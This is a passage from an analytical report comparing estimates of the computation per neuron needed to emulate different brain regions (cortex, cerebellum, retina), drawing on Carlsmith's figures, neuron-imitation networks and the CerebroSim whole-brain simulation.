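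If every neuron in the brain needed this network's 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the total would be 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's preferred figure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this result to argue that Carlsmith's estimate is too low, on the grounds that he compares a real neuron with a single unit in an artificial network. This criticism isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith's range allows up to a million FLOP/s for each neuron's firing, and he names this network as a reason the range might be too low. The paper also describes the network as predicting recordings from living cells in a dish, but the network was imitating a simulation.

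The bigger difficulty is that reproducing what a component does can take far less compute than copying the component itself. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. A program may be able to skip a similar amount of detail in neurons. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways.

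Even if 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is right for a cortical neuron, that doesn't show that regions differ. If every neuron needed that much compute, the total would rise but the scaling factors would stay the same. Dendrites are a reason to reject a shared figure only if they compute more in some regions than in others. They probably do, since a granule cell's four excitatory inputs, each either active or silent, can form only 16 combinations at any moment, which leaves its dendrites little to compute. The retina is less clear, since Baccus said that some retinal cells have dendritic spikes too. His laboratory had not improved its predictions by adding layers to its models, though he had sometimes thought another layer might be necessary.

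### Are some neurons harder to imitate than others?

Newer work uses the same method to compare neurons. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, uses detailed models of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal neurons from across the layers of the cortex. The team gave each model random inputs and trained a three-layer network, the same size for every neuron, to predict its spikes. The network makes more mistakes when a neuron is harder to imitate. The team trained three networks for each neuron, and all 72 are available in *FCI neuron TCNs*.

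They express the result as a Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. A perfect network has an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and 0.9 gives an index of 1.

The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. Converted back through the formula, these averages mean the network typically fell short of a perfect AUC by 0.0058 for a human neuron, about twice the 0.0028 for a rat neuron. In humans, neurons in layers 2 and 3 were more complex than those in layers 4 and 5. The order was reversed in rats, with layer 5 neurons more complex than those in layers 2 and 3. The gap between species isn't specific to one network size, because *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal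 neurons* reports that example human neurons were harder to imitate than rat ones at every network depth.

The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of complexity, accounting for 74% of the variation. This supports Moravec's view that larger neurons do more computing, at least among pyramidal cells. But for a given dendritic area, neurons with more of their dendritic length in the first and last segments of their branches tended to be less complex than neurons with more of it between branching points. With the same rat-type synapses in all 24 neurons, the human neurons were still more complex on average, but the gap narrowed.

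The index can't be converted into FLOP/s, because the same network does the same number of operations for all 24 neurons and only its accuracy changes. A neuron with twice the error might need a slightly larger network or a much larger one. The comparison also leaves out granule, Purkinje and retinal cells, which matter most for scaling between regions.

Dendrite size gives a rough idea of how well a cortical compute figure would fit the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3. The averages in two parts of the human hippocampus are 12.5 and 18.6 millimetres. If size is a fair guide, a cortical figure might fit the hippocampus reasonably well but be far too high for granule cells.

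### Compute per neuron in the retina and the visual cortex

If one figure for compute per neuron holds across the brain, estimates from different regions should give similar values. Carlsmith provides the numbers needed to check this for the retina and the visual cortex but doesn't make the comparison, so the calculation here is this report's own. It divides each retinal estimate by 100 million neurons or 0.2 grams. For the visual cortex, it divides by only the share of the neurons or mass that Carlsmith assigns to classifying images, and assumes the whole visual cortex weighs about 280 grams.

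| Estimate | Task | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec | Detect edges and motion | 10 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Retina, salamander network | Predict spikes | 10⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Retina, primate network | Predict spikes | 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Visual cortex, low case | Classify photographs | 10² to 10³ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Visual cortex, middle case | Classify photographs | 10⁴ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
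| Visual cortex, high case | Classify photographs | 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ | 10¹³ |

Changing the task from detecting edges to predicting spikes raises the retina's estimated compute per neuron by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 for the same cells. For useful visual tasks, moving from the retina to the visual cortex raises the estimate by a factor of 10 to 10,000 in the low and middle cases. The definition of the task therefore affects the estimate more than the change of region does.

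The high case is an exception by neurons, because it puts the visual cortex 30,000 to 300,000 times above Moravec's figure for the retina. But it includes a thousandfold quality factor that Carlsmith more or less invented. By mass, even the high case is only about 2,400 times above Moravec's figure, so the task still matters more.

The comparison doesn't even show which region needs more compute per neuron. A cortical neuron needs more than a retinal one if we start from Moravec's figure, but usually less if we start from the networks. It is also unclear whether the retina needs unusually high compute per gram. On the networks' figures, a gram of retina needs at least four times as much compute as a gram of visual cortex in all three cases. On Moravec's figure, it needs about as much in the low case and far less in the others.

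The task makes just as much difference within the cortex. Classifying photographs takes 100 to 100,000 FLOP/s per neuron in the low and middle cases, while imitating a single pyramidal neuron takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 to 100 million times as much.

Imitating a neuron takes far less compute in the retina, at 10⁵ to 10⁶ FLOP/s, than in the cortex, but much of that gap comes from spreading one network's compute over many retinal neurons. A salamander retina network that serves only one ganglion cell needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, twice as much as Beniaguev's network needs for one cortical neuron. The retinal figure falls to 10⁵ because Carlsmith lets 2,500 ganglion cells share a network, and because the retina has about 100 neurons for every ganglion cell. Beniaguev's network imitates one neuron in isolation, so it doesn't show how much computation a model of many cortical neurons could share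 among them.

This cross-check is weak because the visual-cortex figures depend on Carlsmith's guess about how much of the region classifies images. A different guess could make them match almost any figure for the retina, so they neither confirm nor rule out that the two regions share one value.

### Adding up the regions

We can give each region its own compute figure per neuron and add the results. The table uses 16 billion neurons for the cortex and 69 billion for the cerebellum. It assumes 10,000 FLOP/s per cortical neuron, which is about what the Izhikevich model requires and is the low end of the middle case for the visual cortex.

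| Cost of a cerebellar neuron, relative to a cortical one | Cortex, FLOP/s | Cerebellum, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP/s | Cerebellum's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 4% |
| 10% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 30% |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 68% |
| 100% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 8.5 × 10¹⁴ | 81% |

A hundredfold change in the compute per cerebellar neuron changes the whole-brain total about fivefold. The low end of that hundredfold range is roughly the compute needed to model a granule cell as a simple threshold unit, and the high end is the compute needed to model it with Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

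Purkinje cells are the obvious reason to doubt that range, since each has far more inputs than a cortical neuron. If compute rises in proportion to inputs, all the Purkinje cells together would need the same compute as 0.3 to 3.3 billion cortical neurons. Averaged over all cerebellar neurons, that adds 0.5% to 5% of a cortical neuron's compute to each. For the cerebellum to match the cortex through its Purkinje cells alone, each Purkinje cell would need about 530 to 1,070 times the compute of a cortical neuron. Nobody has shown that they need this much, but dendrites that require unusually large amounts of compute would matter most in a cell with up to a million inputs.

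The rest of the brain makes little difference unless its neurons need far more compute than cortical neurons. It has only 0.7 billion neurons, which would add 4% to the lowest total in the table if each needed as much compute as a cortical neuron. To double that total, each would need about 24 times as much.

Adding up regions also reduces the effect of an error in one region's figure. When an estimate scales up from the cerebellum, a tenfold error in the compute per cerebellar neuron makes the whole-brain figure ten times too high or too low. In a sum over regions, raising the compute per cerebellar neuron from 1% to 10% of a cortical neuron's increases the total by only 37%.

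The compute assigned to each cortical neuron matters much more. The low and middle cases for the visual cortex range from 100 to 100,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and if the cerebellar ratio stays constant, the whole-brain total would vary by the same factor of 1,000. The retina's 100 million neurons contribute almost nothing to that total, so a good retinal figure helps only if it also applies to the cortex.

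### How whole-brain simulations assign costs

Anyone simulating a whole brain has to choose a neuron model for each region. *CORTEX* (2024) reports that nobody had yet simulated the human cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus together at full size. Separate projects had simulated a layered cortex with 5 billion neurons and a cerebellum with 68 billion. The cerebellar simulation had 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron, and ran 578 times slower than real time, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A cerebellar model can therefore have far fewer connections per neuron than the cortex has.

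In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in China. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion in the cerebellum, brainstem and other deep structures. Every block uses a circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so updating a cerebellar neuron should take about as much compute as updating a cortical one, as in the last row of the table above.

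The simulation's distribution of synapses could be even further from the anatomy. It averages about 1,200 synapses per neuron. If that average holds in every region, about 81 trillion of its 100 trillion synapses are outside the cortex, whereas counts from real tissue indicate that at least 80% of the brain's synapses are inside it. Feng and colleagues also left out learning, because they judged the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. They aimed to reproduce the brain's resting activity in health and in epilepsy, not to make the simulation perform tasks. Using the same kind of model for all neurons is a reasonable simplification for that purpose, but it isn't evidence that they need the same compute to perform their functions.

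The speed of such a simulation is also a poor guide to how much compute the brain requires. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only about 1% of the peak capacity of the processors it used. Delivering spikes takes little arithmetic but a lot of searching through memory, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains. A region with many scattered connections could therefore take up much of the machine's time while needing few floating-point operations.

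*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* likewise cautions that the compute a simulation needs depends on its scale, programming and target accuracy. Feng and colleagues mention a simulation of the mouse cortex with 9 million much more detailed neurons, which ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 30% of CerebroSim's speed for nearly 10,000 times fewer neurons. The comparison is rough because neither figure is the speed needed to simulate a brain in real time, but the level of detail evidently affects the compute per neuron far more than a fivefold uncertainty about the cerebellum affects the total.
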